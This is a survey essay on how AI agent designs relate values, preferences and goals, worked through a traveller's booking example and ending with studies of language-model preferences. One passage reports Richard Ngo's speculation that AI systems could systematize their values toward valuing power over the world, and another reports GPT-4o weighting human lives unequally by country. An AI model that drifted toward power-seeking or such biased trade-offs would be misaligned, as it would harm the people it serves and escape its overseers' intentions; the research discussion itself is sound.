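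If goals involve commitment, values can't be defined as goals, but this doesn't refute Schwartz's definition because he uses "goal" more loosely. The paper-clip maker of the AI literature is a mixed case. Its desire for as many paper clips as possible is like a value because it has no end point, but it concerns a single product and is useless for judging most other things.

### Evaluations with the goal missing

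*A cognitive approach to values* (Miceli and Castelfranchi, 1989) connects values and goals more subtly. It defines an evaluation as a belief that something has the power to achieve a certain goal. For example, one might believe that boots with thick soles are good for walking in snow. Consoli, who draws on Miceli and Castelfranchi's later work, describes evaluations as beliefs about "what is good for what" and why.

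According to Miceli and Castelfranchi, a value is a "cut off" evaluation, one that doesn't specify a goal. When people say that altruism is a value, they mean that it is good, but they don't say what it is good for and may not know. This explains why it is hard to prove someone's values wrong. We can test whether boots are good for walking in snow by wearing them there, but we can't test whether altruism is good until someone says what it is supposed to achieve. In *The role of evaluation in cognition and social interaction* (2000), they list "unfalsifiable" among the typical features of values, along with "indefinite", "normative" and "terminal".

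They also describe values as very general and as having "generative power". Suppose Ana's parents saved every autumn to pay for heating in the winter. They taught her that saving is good, and she kept the lesson but forgot about the heating. She can now apply it to fares and coats, and set herself goals that her parents never had, such as paying less than €150 for a journey. If she had learned only to save for heating bills, she would have no use for the lesson in a warm flat.

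On this account, the notion of a goal comes first because it is part of the definition of an evaluation. Particular values can still come before particular goals, because agents adopt goals based on their values. The two claims are compatible because the first is about reduction by definition and the second is about reduction by derivation.

The definition is doubtful for values that don't seem to have lost a goal. Someone who thinks honesty is good in itself would deny that a goal is missing, and would not be puzzled if nobody could find one. Miceli and Castelfranchi can reply that an evaluation cut off from its goal feels exactly like this to the person who holds it. That may be true of Ana's thrift, but the reply would make the account hard to test, since both finding a goal and failing to find one would be consistent with the theory.

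### Deriving goals from values

Atkinson and Bench-Capon start from values and use them to justify goals and actions. Their argument scheme, a template for arguments about what to do, has five parts:

| Part of the scheme | Ana's argument |
|---|---|
| Current circumstances | It is Sunday, and Ana is at home |
| Action | She takes the night train |
| New circumstances | She is in the city at 08:00 on Monday, with €180 less |
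| Goal achieved | She is in the city by 09:00 |
| Value promoted | Keeping professional promises |

The goal is the part of the new circumstances that matters, and the value is the reason it matters. Anyone can challenge the argument with 17 critical questions. For example, they can ask whether Ana is at home, whether she could achieve the same goal by air, and whether the train demotes some other value, such as thrift. They can also ask whether the goal really promotes the value, which it might not if the organisers have moved her session to Tuesday.

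To let software work with such arguments, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a transition system, a network of states linked by possible moves. Each move depends on what all the agents do. If Ana goes to the station and the drivers go on strike, she ends up on the platform instead of in the city. Their 2007 version added a list of values and labelled each move as promoting a value (+), demoting it (−) or leaving it unaffected (=).

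The labels belong to moves rather than states because the starting point matters. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, ending up with $100 promotes wealth only if you started with less; if you started with $500, you have become poorer. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), a framework for agents that act in physical surroundings, applies the same idea to subgoals. Reading a book adds more "enrichment" if the agent has already turned on the light. A goal describes only where the agent should end up, so we can't tell from the goal alone whether achieving it would promote a value.

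However, plain labels lose a lot of information. Compared with staying at home, the train and the flight both promote Ana's professional promises and demote environmental care, thrift and family time. They get the same labels even though the flight emits 210 kg more CO2. According to Zurek and Mokkas, later versions of the system can also calculate how far a move promotes or demotes each value.

### Why the goals came back

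By 2014, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had found a different fault in their own system. The system described a goal as a fixed set of basic facts, so an agent could achieve it in only one way, and some applications had dropped goals altogether. Values had become "simply labels on transitions", and the system did not record the reasons for them. If a designer labelled the night train as promoting Ana's professional promises, the label would stay even if the organisers moved her session to Tuesday.

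Their revision adds two sets of rules. One set defines goals in terms of basic facts, so that Ana can be "in the city on time" by train or by air. The other uses goals to work out the labels:

affects(promises, current state, next state, +) if "in the city on time" is false in the current state and true in the next

A rule can compare a condition before and after a move in four ways, which gives four types of goal:

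| Type of goal | Condition now | Condition afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | False | True | Ana is in the city |
| Remedy | True | False | Ana is thirsty |
| Maintenance | True | True | Ana's passport is valid |
| Avoidance | False | False | Ana is stranded at an airport |

Logically, achievement and maintenance goals would be enough, since remedying thirst is the same as achieving its absence, and avoiding being stranded is the same as maintaining not being stranded. The difference between changing something and preserving it can affect decisions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that an agent could copy people's aversion to losses by giving maintenance and avoidance goals priority over achievement and remedy goals.

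The revision is good evidence against replacing goals with values. Two researchers who favour starting from values had built a system in which goals played almost no role, and they had to restore goals to explain when an action promotes a value. But the restored goals are conditions that a rule can check, and they involve no commitment. The revision therefore shows that values need such conditions, but it doesn't show that an agent must stick to them.

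An agent's values and their ranking aren't enough to predict its goals, which also depend on its rules about what promotes or demotes each value. In another of their examples, Mary and Jane each have a partner in Britain and an offer of a better job in Australia. Both value money, relationships and happiness, and they could rank the three in the same order. But under Jane's rules, success promotes happiness, while under Mary's, living apart from a partner demotes it. Jane takes the job, and Mary turns it down if she ranks happiness above money.

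A value may even stop producing goals for a while. Atkinson and Bench-Capon let an agent need money only up to a threshold. Suppose a worker needs €80 a day and earns €10 an hour for eight hours. He already has enough, so the chance to work a ninth hour gives him no goal. If his employer cuts the rate to €9, he earns only €72 in eight hours. A ninth hour would bring him to €81, so he accepts it if he still has enough free time. This complicates the objection that values can't be completed, since the worker had all the money he wanted before the pay cut. However, his response to the cut shows that he never stopped valuing money.

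In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) find these threshold rules too complex. They also object that labels on moves don't show which facts promote a value, although the 2014 rules largely address this. In their own model, an agent sets a minimum for each value and accepts only facts that reach it. For example, someone with a high standard for taste rejects a bad coffee that someone with a low standard would drink. The agent rules out actions that would bring about an unacceptable fact.

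This filter is simple, but it doesn't determine the goal. In Wyner and colleagues' worked example, three of four facts pass the agent's minimums, and its goal is to bring about just one of them. The agent's values rule out the fourth fact, but the researchers themselves picked the goal from the other three.

### Whether values can replace desires

In 2014, Atkinson and Bench-Capon went further, writing of BDI agents that "we replace desires" with values, which they described as persistent aims and aspirations. A standard BDI program starts with a list of desired states but doesn't represent why they are desired. Their agent works out what to want from its values and its present situation, which they considered more economical and a more plausible account of thinking.

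One advantage of deriving goals from values is that the agent's desires change when they should. Someone may want to visit New Orleans without wanting to live there. If a program stores "be in New Orleans" as a permanent desire, a programmer has to delete it after the visit and perhaps put it back later. A value such as enjoyment can support going there in the spring and coming home a week later without anyone editing the program's desires. The agent can also justify its goals better, because, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out, "I want it because I want it" is no explanation.

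The longer 2016 version, also called *States, goals and values*, makes the weaker claim that values justify desires instead of replacing them, and that the approach is more "transparent" rather than more economical. This is an improvement, because someone has to write the rules that link values to goals, and those rules may well be as long as a list of desires.

The weaker claim also leaves room for desires that no value justifies. Watson's squash player wants to hit his opponent and sees nothing good in doing so. Lorini also separates goals based on values from goals based on desires or bodily needs, and his account covers only the first kind. If a theorist called the player's satisfaction "happiness" and counted it as a value, every desire would serve a value by definition, and we would learn nothing about the player from being told that his does.

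*States, goals and values* cites Aristotle in support. He wrote that every art has an end, such as health in medicine or victory in generalship, and that people do everything else for the sake of that end. These examples suit a theory with both goals and values better than one with values alone, because victory in a battle is a goal that a general can finish achieving, while health is a value that still matters to a doctor after a patient is cured.

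### A fourth value for Ana

We can use Ana's trip to test numerically whether goals can be derived from values. All three of her values favoured video, so either her goal adds something to them or we left out a value.

Suppose the missing value is keeping professional promises. Ana has promised to chair a session that opens at 09:00. The train and the flight both score 1, because she would be there in person, and video scores 0.3, because she could help to run the session from a screen but not do all that she promised. We give this value a weight of w and multiply the original weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 by 1 − w, so that all four still add up to 1. On the first three values, the train scored 0.50 and video 1.00. Their new totals are

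train: 0.50 × (1 − w) + 1 × w = 0.50 + 0.50w

video: 1.00 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w = 1.00 − 0.70w

The train scores higher if 1.20w is greater than 0.50, so w has to exceed about 0.42. If promises matter that much to Ana, her assistant can derive the decision to travel from her values. The threshold depends on how well Ana can keep the promise by video. If video scored 0.5, w would have to exceed 0.5, and if it scored 0, w would have to exceed only a third.

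The derivation succeeds here without Ana's commitment to her goal, but it still uses the goal's content. To score the options on promise-keeping, the assistant has to check whether Ana would be in the city by 09:00, which is the condition that made up her goal. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's rules use goals in the same way.

Now suppose that w is 0.45 and Ana has decided to take the train. The railway then raises the fare from €180 to €200 and moves the departure from 14:00 to noon, so the train scores 0 for both thrift and family time.

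| Option | First three values, × 0.55 | Promises, × 0.45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, €180, leaves 14:00 | 0.275 | 0.450 | 0.725 |
| Train, €200, leaves noon | 0.231 | 0.450 | 0.681 |
| Flight | 0.176 | 0.450 | 0.626 |
| Video | 0.550 | 0.135 | 0.685 |

Either change alone would have left the train with the highest total, but together they put video ahead by 0.004. An assistant that always picks the option with the highest total would cancel the trip, but an agent committed to being in the city would still travel, because the conference is going ahead and the train still runs.

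One could defend the assistant as simply being consistent. Ana's values would have favoured video if the fare had been €200 and the departure noon from the start, and it is odd to let a decision she made under better conditions override what she cares about now. Gustafsson would make a similar point about sunk costs.

In this case, though, the committed agent seems more reasonable. The weights aren't nearly accurate enough for a difference of 0.004 to matter. If Ana had said 0.46 instead of 0.45, the train would still have scored higher. The decision is also unstable. If the fare dropped to €190 the next morning, the train would score higher again, by 0.6865 to 0.685, and the assistant would have to tell the organisers that she was coming after all. They can't plan a session around her if a €10 difference in the fare decides whether she attends.

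The scores can include some of this disadvantage. Once Ana has told the organisers that she will be there in person, backing out breaks a firmer promise, and video might deserve 0.2 instead of 0.3. Its total then falls to 0.64, and the train scores higher even at €200. So her values can explain much of her persistence when other people rely on her, but less of it if she decided privately. In that case, the remaining reason to stick to the decision is that it saves her from making it again every time a fare changes.

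Commitment looks much worse if the changes are large. Suppose the flight sells out and the train fare rises to €1,000. Ana could still pay it and the conference would still take place, so if her persistent goal depended only on the conference, she would pay. Following her values is clearly better. She could avoid the problem by making her goal depend on a reasonable fare as well, but she would be relying on thrift, one of her values, to judge that €1,000 is unreasonable.

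Zurek and Mokkas's minimums can give the steadier result without a stored commitment. If Ana requires at least 0.9 for keeping promises, video fails at any fare, and the €200 train passes. If she also requires at least 0 for thrift, the highest acceptable fare is €200, so the €1,000 train fails too. When both the train and the flight are available, the minimums leave more than one acceptable option, so Zurek and Mokkas add a "practical goal", the one acceptable option that the agent is going to pursue. An agent can have only one practical goal at a time, and when two options are equally good, its values don't determine which one becomes the goal.

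## Agent designs that use values, preferences and goals together

A designer who gives an agent values, preferences and goals must decide what each one does and when. If Ana's assistant scores every option on her original three values and books the highest-scoring one, she attends by video, but if it first removes the options that fail her goal, she travels. Existing designs differ in how they order these steps, and the order affects what an agent can explain and how it handles change.

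### Arguments and audiences

In 2003 Trevor Bench-Capon introduced value-based argumentation, which models a decision as a dispute between arguments. It extends an earlier theory by Phan Minh Dung, in which arguments attack one another and a reasoner accepts a set of arguments that can defend itself. Bench-Capon attaches a value to each argument and calls a ranking of the values an "audience". An argument defeats the one it attacks unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

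Suppose there are two arguments about Ana's trip:

- Take the train, because it emits less CO2 (environmental care).
- Take the flight, because it is cheaper (thrift).

Each attacks the other, since Ana can't do both. The outcome depends on the audience:

| Audience | Train argument's attack | Flight argument's attack | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental care above thrift | Succeeds | Fails | Train |
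| Thrift above environmental care | Fails | Succeeds | Flight |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact and every argument and still reach opposite conclusions, and the framework shows exactly where they disagree. If an audience ranks the two values equally, both attacks succeed. The audience can then defend either argument but not both together, and the framework doesn't determine which.

Some objections shouldn't depend on anyone's values. If the airline has withdrawn the €120 fare, the argument for the flight fails even for someone who puts thrift first. Bench-Capon handles such cases by treating truth as a value that every reasonable audience ranks highest.

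Goals have no special role in this basic framework, but Luo and colleagues give them one in their model of the robot that has to reach a pharmacy. They count a sequence of actions as a plan only if it achieves the agent's goal, so the robot never considers arguments for staying at home. Each value that a plan promotes or demotes then yields an argument for or against it. The shortcut through the neighbour's garden demotes privacy, so it has only an argument against it. Crossing away from the crosswalk promotes privacy, but the argument against it from safety defeats the argument from privacy.

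Oddly, a plan gets support only if it promotes at least one of the robot's values. A fourth route that harmed nobody and kept the robot dry, but promoted none of those values, would have no argument in its favour.

Luo and colleagues chose argumentation partly because it is hard to turn a ranking of values into a ranking of plans. Suppose one plan promotes the most and the least important of four values, and a rival promotes the two in between. The ranking of values doesn't determine which plan is better. In their framework, the most important value has strict priority. The argument from that value defeats both arguments for the rival, so the agent chooses the first plan. Neither framework represents amounts, so the argument that the train emits less would be just as strong if the train saved only one kilogram of emissions and cost €1,000 more.

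### Choosing a plan and filling in a goal

BDI agents usually work from a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. In AgentSpeak(L), a widely used language for such agents, an agent with a new goal searches the library for plans written for that goal and keeps those whose conditions it believes hold. A selection function then picks one of these plans, by default the first on the list.

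In *No Pizza for You* (2017), by Stephen Cranefield and colleagues, goals trigger plans, and the agent uses values at this last step to choose among them. For Ana's assistant, the goal of getting her to the city by 09:00 would trigger a train plan and a flight plan. If the train were full, the assistant would rule out that plan. It would then use Ana's values only to compare whatever plans remained. It would never consider video, because video isn't a way of getting her to the city.

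A BDI agent often has to choose a plan before it knows how it will carry out the details. The flight plan may include the subgoal of reaching the airport, which Ana could do by bus or by taxi, at very different prices. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues describe two earlier ways of using preferences to guide the choice of plan. In one, the designer records the effects of plans, and the software passes this information up the tree of goals and subgoals before the agent starts work. In the other, each plan contains a rule for calculating how good it is in the current situation. This avoids looking ahead but requires the designer to assign numbers to plans.

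Mohajeriparizi and colleagues use preferences to determine what to achieve, rather than to select a plan for achieving it. They call a goal such as "order a meal" abstract because it leaves open exactly what to achieve. Their agent makes the goal concrete by filling in the missing details with the most preferred options. The preferences are ceteris paribus statements of the kind used in CP-nets, each with an added condition that determines whether it applies given the agent's beliefs.

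Their example is an agent that can eat at a French or an Italian restaurant. It prefers fish at the French restaurant and meat at the Italian one. It also prefers vegetable soup with fish and fish soup with meat, and red wine with vegetable soup and white wine with fish soup. If it is already in a restaurant, it prefers to stay there. When told to order a meal while in the French restaurant, it stays and chooses vegetable soup, fish and red wine from eight possible meals. The default rule would have sent it to the Italian restaurant only because that plan came first.

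If the agent is at home and the request specifies meat, it goes to the Italian restaurant and orders fish soup and white wine. The choice of restaurant depends on the dish, and the preferred dish depends on the restaurant. An ordinary CP-net can't represent this circular dependence. The agent avoids the circularity because its preferences between dishes aren't active until it arrives at a restaurant.

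This flexibility makes it easy for a designer to write statements that contradict each other in some unforeseen situation, and the agent then falls back on the first available option. The design also doesn't include values. The agent prefers fish at the French restaurant, but its program contains no reason for that preference, so the agent can't extend it to a Spanish restaurant.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

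*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes a model in which an agent derives its preferences from its values. The agent first evaluates its options, using a separate procedure for each value to score or rank them. It then weighs these results against each other, a step called commensuration, to produce an overall ranking where it can, and leaves options unranked where it can't. Finally, it uses a decision procedure to act on this ranking, even if the ranking is incomplete.

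For Ana, evaluation would score each option using her grounding functions. Commensuration might use a weighted sum, but the paper suggests that it could also put some values strictly before others, or keep one value within a set range while maximising the rest. If Ana can't settle on one set of weights, this stage leaves a preferential gap between the train and the flight. The decision procedure then needs a rule for gaps, such as asking her or picking either option.

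The paper offers this as a description of how people decide, not as a design for AI systems. It doesn't claim that people go through all three stages every time. Someone who always takes the same train may be acting on the stored result of an earlier decision, and we can still understand her habit through her values.

As a description of people, the model includes little about goals, though the paper lists acts of will, such as the intention to pursue a particular career, among the reasons people act on. But if an intention is one more consideration to weigh, a slightly better offer can outweigh it, whereas Bratman argued that intentions usually stop us from considering such offers at all. A version of the model for people who plan ahead would need to filter options before evaluating them.

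### Ana's trip from start to finish

We can combine parts of these designs into one pipeline for Ana's assistant:

1. Remove every option that would not get her to the city by 09:00 on Monday. This removes video.
2. Score the remaining options on each of her three values.
3. Combine the scores. With weights of 0.5 for environmental care, 0.2 for thrift and 0.3 for family time, the train gets 0.50 and the flight 0.32, so the train ranks first.
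4. Commit to the train, and then use her narrower preferences to fill in details such as which berth to book.

The same steps tell the assistant what to do when the news changes:

| News | Ana's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything runs | Kept | Train |
| The trains stop | Kept, since she can still fly | Flight |
| The trains and flights stop | Dropped as impossible | Video |
| The organisers cancel the conference | Dropped, since its reason is gone | No trip and no video call |

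When all transport stops, the goal lapses and no longer rules out video, which Ana's values already ranked first, so the assistant doesn't need a separate rule for strikes. If it can also consider not attending, though, her three original values aren't enough to decide. Skipping the session costs nothing, emits nothing and keeps her at home, so it ties with video at 1.00. Her fourth value, keeping professional promises, breaks the tie in favor of video, which lets her do part of her job as chair.

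The order of the steps also matters if the assistant scores options relative to one another. Suppose it gives the best available option 1 and the worst 0 on each value. If it scores all three options before removing video, the train gets 0.42 and the flight 0.29. If it removes video first, they tie at 0.50, because the €60 difference between them is now the whole price range instead of a third of it. Scoring video, which Ana was never going to take, therefore changes how the other two rank. Fixed scales, such as the grounding functions we used earlier, avoid this.

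### When a value should produce a goal

Suppose the strike ends at noon on Sunday. The 14:00 train is running again, but the assistant has deleted Ana's goal, and based on her original three values it would leave her at home. But she still has her reason to go, because she promised to chair the session. The assistant should either suspend goals instead of deleting them, or be able to produce the goal again from the value behind it.

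Some agents with values may have no goals. Morgan and Wyner found it unclear whether many of the agents in their review represent a target at all. An agent might make each choice in line with its values and reach a good outcome without aiming for it. They point out that an agent with an explicit goal can plan further ahead and accept a worse step now for a better result later. When Ana leaves home at 14:00 on Sunday, that step by itself reduces family time and promotes nothing, so an agent that judged each step separately would stay home.

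A defender of values could reply that the assistant should score whole journeys instead of steps. This works for a single trip, but the assistant must work out every journey to the end before it acts. With a goal, it can choose the destination first and work out the details later.

This suggests one way to decide when a value should produce a goal. Thrift usually doesn't need one, because the assistant can apply it whenever Ana buys something. Keeping her promise needs a goal because it takes coordinated steps over several days and other people are relying on the result. By this test, the strike should also produce a new goal, because to chair by video Ana has to send her slides in advance and test the connection before Monday morning.

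The test identifies when a goal would be useful, but it doesn't limit how many goals an agent adopts. Caring about the environment could lead to endless projects, from insulating Ana's roof to lobbying her employer. An assistant also has to consider how much time Ana has and what she has authorised it to do.

### Stored and recomputed preferences

Once the assistant has worked out that Ana prefers the train, it can store this result or work it out again whenever it needs it. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues' agent works it out again each time. It stores general statements and derives the best option from them and its current beliefs. This keeps its choices up to date, but it has to repeat the work.

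A stored ranking is quicker to use but can go out of date without warning. The assistant can reduce this risk by also storing how large a change would alter the ranking. With the weights above, the train scores 0.18 higher than the flight, and each extra euro of fare lowers an option's score by 0.001. If nothing else changes, the train fare would have to rise by €180, to €360, for the two to tie, so the assistant can ignore smaller increases.

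The assistant has to store some of Ana's preferences because it can't derive them from her values. For example, none of her three values implies that she prefers the upper berth, so the assistant would lose that information if it deleted her statement.

Storing a preference and keeping a commitment both save the assistant from deciding again, but the assistant should treat them differently when its scores change. If the flight comes to score slightly higher than the train, the assistant should correct a stored preference for the train, but a commitment to the train may still be worth keeping. If the assistant had stored only "train", it couldn't tell whether that was a preference or a commitment.

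A change in one input can also affect the others:

| What changes | What the assistant has to revise |
|---|---|
| The train fare | The thrift score and perhaps the ranking |
| Ana gives family time more weight | The ranking, and perhaps goals that depended on the old weights |
| Family time now means eating together | The scores, and then probably the weights |
| Ana says she prefers the flight | Possibly the weights, the grounding functions or neither |

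A full point for family time used to stand for ten hours at home and now stands for one dinner, so a weight of 0.3 may no longer be right.

The last row is the hardest because a preference alone doesn't show the reason for it, so it is better for the assistant to ask Ana why she has it. If she just sleeps badly on trains and the assistant responds by lowering the weight on environmental care, it may later make worse choices about her heating.

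### When values change

The pipeline treats Ana's list of values as fixed. In *Value systematization*, a forum post mainly about advanced AI, Richard Ngo offers a hypothesis about how such a list might change. An agent may come to represent its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, a process he calls value systematization. For example, someone with many separate worries about damage to nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist.

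Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, which means preserving the values and goals an agent already has. Utilitarianism is his clearest example of putting simplicity first. It replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare, which contradicts some of those intuitions. A person who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, come to value it only for its effects, and start lying whenever a lie does more good.

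Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. If an AI system values acquiring resources but trains only in environments where money is the sole resource, it may come to value only money.

Suppose Ana comes to see thrift and environmental care as two cases of not wasting things. Her list of values is shorter, but she still has to decide whether €60 or 210 kg of CO2 is the greater waste. Her assistant would have to move that trade-off from its weights into the grounding function for the new value. Ana may also revise old judgements and decide, for example, that taking a seat on a half-empty plane wastes nothing if it will take off with or without her. Preferences that the assistant had stored under her old values would then be out of date, as would any goal she had adopted purely to cut emissions.

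A commenter on the post asks why an agent would make such a change. If it ultimately cares about three things, noticing that one simple principle would generate all three gives it no reason to care about the principle instead. It could use the principle as a shortcut and keep checking the results against what it values.

Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to check against. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may not have decided what to do when they conflict, or even what counts as a lie. A broader value can answer such questions, so an agent that tries to correct confused parts of its thinking has a reason to adopt it. This reply is strongest when the old values are unclear, and it doesn't explain why someone with clear values would give any of them up to get a shorter list.

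If AI systems systematize their values, the results could be dangerous. Ngo suggests that a system which values curiosity and access to tools might come to value power over the world, though he calls the idea very speculative. His evidence comes mostly from human morality, and he notes that people rarely feel any urge to systematize their tastes in food. His nearest parallel in machine learning is grokking, in which a neural network that has already fitted its training data suddenly gets much better at new cases. Grokking shows that training can favour simpler solutions, but it doesn't show that training simplifies values.

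### Learning groundings and weights

Most of these designs assume that someone has already written down what each value means and how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn both. They start with a list of value names, learn a grounding function for each value from comparisons, and then learn the weight an agent gives each value from its behaviour.

Behaviour alone wouldn't be enough for the groundings. If an agent always picks option a over b and c, an observer learns nothing about how b compares with c. The researchers therefore use comparisons that state how much better one option is. For options x and y and a value v, the learning program receives the number

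exp(A<sub>v</sub>(x)) ÷ [exp(A<sub>v</sub>(x)) + exp(A<sub>v</sub>(y))]

where A<sub>v</sub> is the true score. A result of 0.5 means that the options serve the value equally well. In the researchers' earlier example of two car routes, the city route gets about 0.57 against the motorway for efficiency and about 0.31 for sustainability. A plain statement that one route is better would give only the order, whereas a weighted sum also needs the size of the difference. The researchers suggest that people could supply this by rating each option on a scale.

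A neural network then adjusts its scores until they match these numbers. To find an agent's weights, a second program starts with trial weights, calculates how an agent with those weights would behave, compares this with the agent's actual behaviour, and adjusts the weights.

Two simulations tested the method. In Firefighters, an agent tackles a fire in a high-rise building, guided by professionalism and by "proximity", which here means saving as many lives as possible even in dangerous conditions. In Roadworld, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

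| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used for learning | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned groundings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Largest error in a learned weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned groundings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

The groundings were easier to learn in Roadworld because each value corresponds directly to a measured feature, such as travel time. The weights were harder to learn. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet these weights reproduced the driver's routes perfectly. Fast roads in the simulation also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel.

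This is a numerical example of the problem of Dana and Farid. The two sets of weights match only as long as time and fuel are correlated. Even in the simulation, the learned weights misranked about 5% of randomly chosen pairs of routes. If the driver bought an electric car, an assistant using those weights could misrank routes much more often.

In Firefighters, the two values conflict more clearly. The simulated firefighters also choose partly at random, taking better actions more often than worse ones. This may have helped, because how often an agent takes an inferior action shows how much worse it considers that action. Roadworld's drivers always take their best route, so their choices don't provide this information.

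These conditions are favourable because the program had access to each simulated agent's full policy when learning the weights, instead of a limited sample of its behaviour. The agents also combined their values by a weighted sum, as the program assumed, which real people may not do. The researchers have tried a related method on real data, but only for single choices, not sequences of actions.

Another assumption is that an agent's values come first and anything else, including its goals, can only break ties. This could go wrong with Ana, who takes the train although video is better on all three of the original values. No set of positive weights on those values can therefore explain her choice. A program that looked for the best fit among weights adding up to 1 would put all the weight on environmental care, where the train comes closest to video and is furthest ahead of the flight. The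 result would imply that Ana doesn't care about money or her family, when in fact she has a goal that the program left out.

### What the designs cost

Value-based argumentation takes little computation if the agent knows how its audience ranks the values. When the ranking is strict and no loop of attacks involves just one value, the successful attacks never form a loop. The agent can then start with the undefeated arguments and work through the rest quickly.

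Deciding whether an argument is acceptable becomes hard when the audience's ranking of values is unknown. With ten values there are 3,628,800 strict rankings. In 2004 Paul Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether at least one audience would accept a given argument is NP-complete, and that deciding whether every audience would accept it is co-NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This hardly matters for Ana's assistant, which can ask for her ranking, but it matters more for software that looks for a proposal everyone in a large group could accept.

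Refining a goal with preferences can also become slow. In the worst case, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues' agent checks every preference statement against every pair of options. This is quick for eight meals, but twenty yes-or-no details produce about a million options and a trillion ordered pairs, so a designer would have to let the agent settle a few details at a time.

For many applications, human effort will probably be the larger burden. Somebody has to write the plans, label their effects and decide what each value means. Learning the groundings instead takes a lot of data. If people had to make Roadworld's 7,000 comparisons at one a minute, they would need about 117 hours for each value. Ana could rank her three options in a few seconds, so a designer can justify this effort only if the same groundings will serve many people or many later decisions.

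## What tests of language models show about the three

Most of the agents described so far store values, preferences and goals in different places, but an agent built on a language model usually doesn't. Suppose Ana's assistant is such an agent. Its task description contains the goal of getting her to the city by 09:00 on Monday, and her message adds that she prefers an upper berth. Its values, such as honesty, come mainly from training, which adjusts the model's internal parameters. Developers describe the values they want a model to have in public documents, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which also covers whose instructions take priority when they conflict. To see what a model learned, we still have to look at its behaviour.

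The model receives the task description, Ana's message and every web page the assistant opens as one long text, and it processes all of it with the same parameters. This architecture doesn't necessarily keep values, preferences and goals separate. Ana can also state a value in her message ("I care about the environment"), and training can instil a mere preference, such as one for short answers. So when the assistant books a train, researchers have to infer whether a value, a preference or a goal was responsible.

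### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The best-known attempt to measure what models prefer comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. A model could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

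P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

These utility functions fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, which violates transitivity. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

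Mazeika and colleagues call these utilities "value systems", but by the definitions above, they measured preferences between outcomes and inferred values from them. Two models could have the same utility function based on different standards, just as Dana and Farid both ranked the train above the flight for different reasons.

Their most widely discussed result compares the utility that models assign to human lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to a model's utility for saving N people, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The logarithm makes such ratios sensitive to small differences in utility. If two countries' curves have the same a, a difference of only 2.3a in b produces a ratio of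 ten to one.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparisons with GPT-4o but added a neutral answer. GPT-4o then consistently valued lives in all countries equally. This may only be a reply it learned in training, since Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny preferring some countries' lives if asked directly. Without the neutral option, GPT-4o's answers also didn't split evenly between countries, as they would have if it were indifferent and picked at random.

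But an agent can regularly choose an option without judging it better, as with Ana and the first flight on the list. GPT-4o does prefer saving people in some countries over people in others if a preference is a disposition to choose, but the forced choices don't settle whether it does if a preference is an overall evaluation.

### How stable the choices are

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured remained stable when they reworded the prompts, translated them into seven languages or added unrelated text. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that other researchers have found models' judgements to depend on wording and on the order of the options. It also proposes that one model's repeated choices may combine several different rankings.

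A mixture of rankings can produce patterns that a single utility function can't. Suppose an assistant uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- train ≻ flight ≻ video
- flight ≻ video ≻ train
- video ≻ train ≻ flight

It then chooses the train over the flight, the flight over video, and video over the train, each two times in three. In the formula above, an option wins more than half the time only if its mean is higher, so no set of means can reproduce this cycle. Cycles were rare in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, but that does not rule out a mixture, since not every mixture produces cycles.

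Changing the task seems to matter more than changing the wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in a neutral setting and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes". The researchers compared each model's answers on each trait between pairs of settings, and found a significant change in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most often, in 33 of its 60 comparisons.

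In a second experiment with 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed about the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. If the utility of N lives is a ln N + b, a change of only 0.9a in b produces a shift of that size. An assistant could therefore rank the categories in nearly the same order in two settings and still make very different trade-offs.

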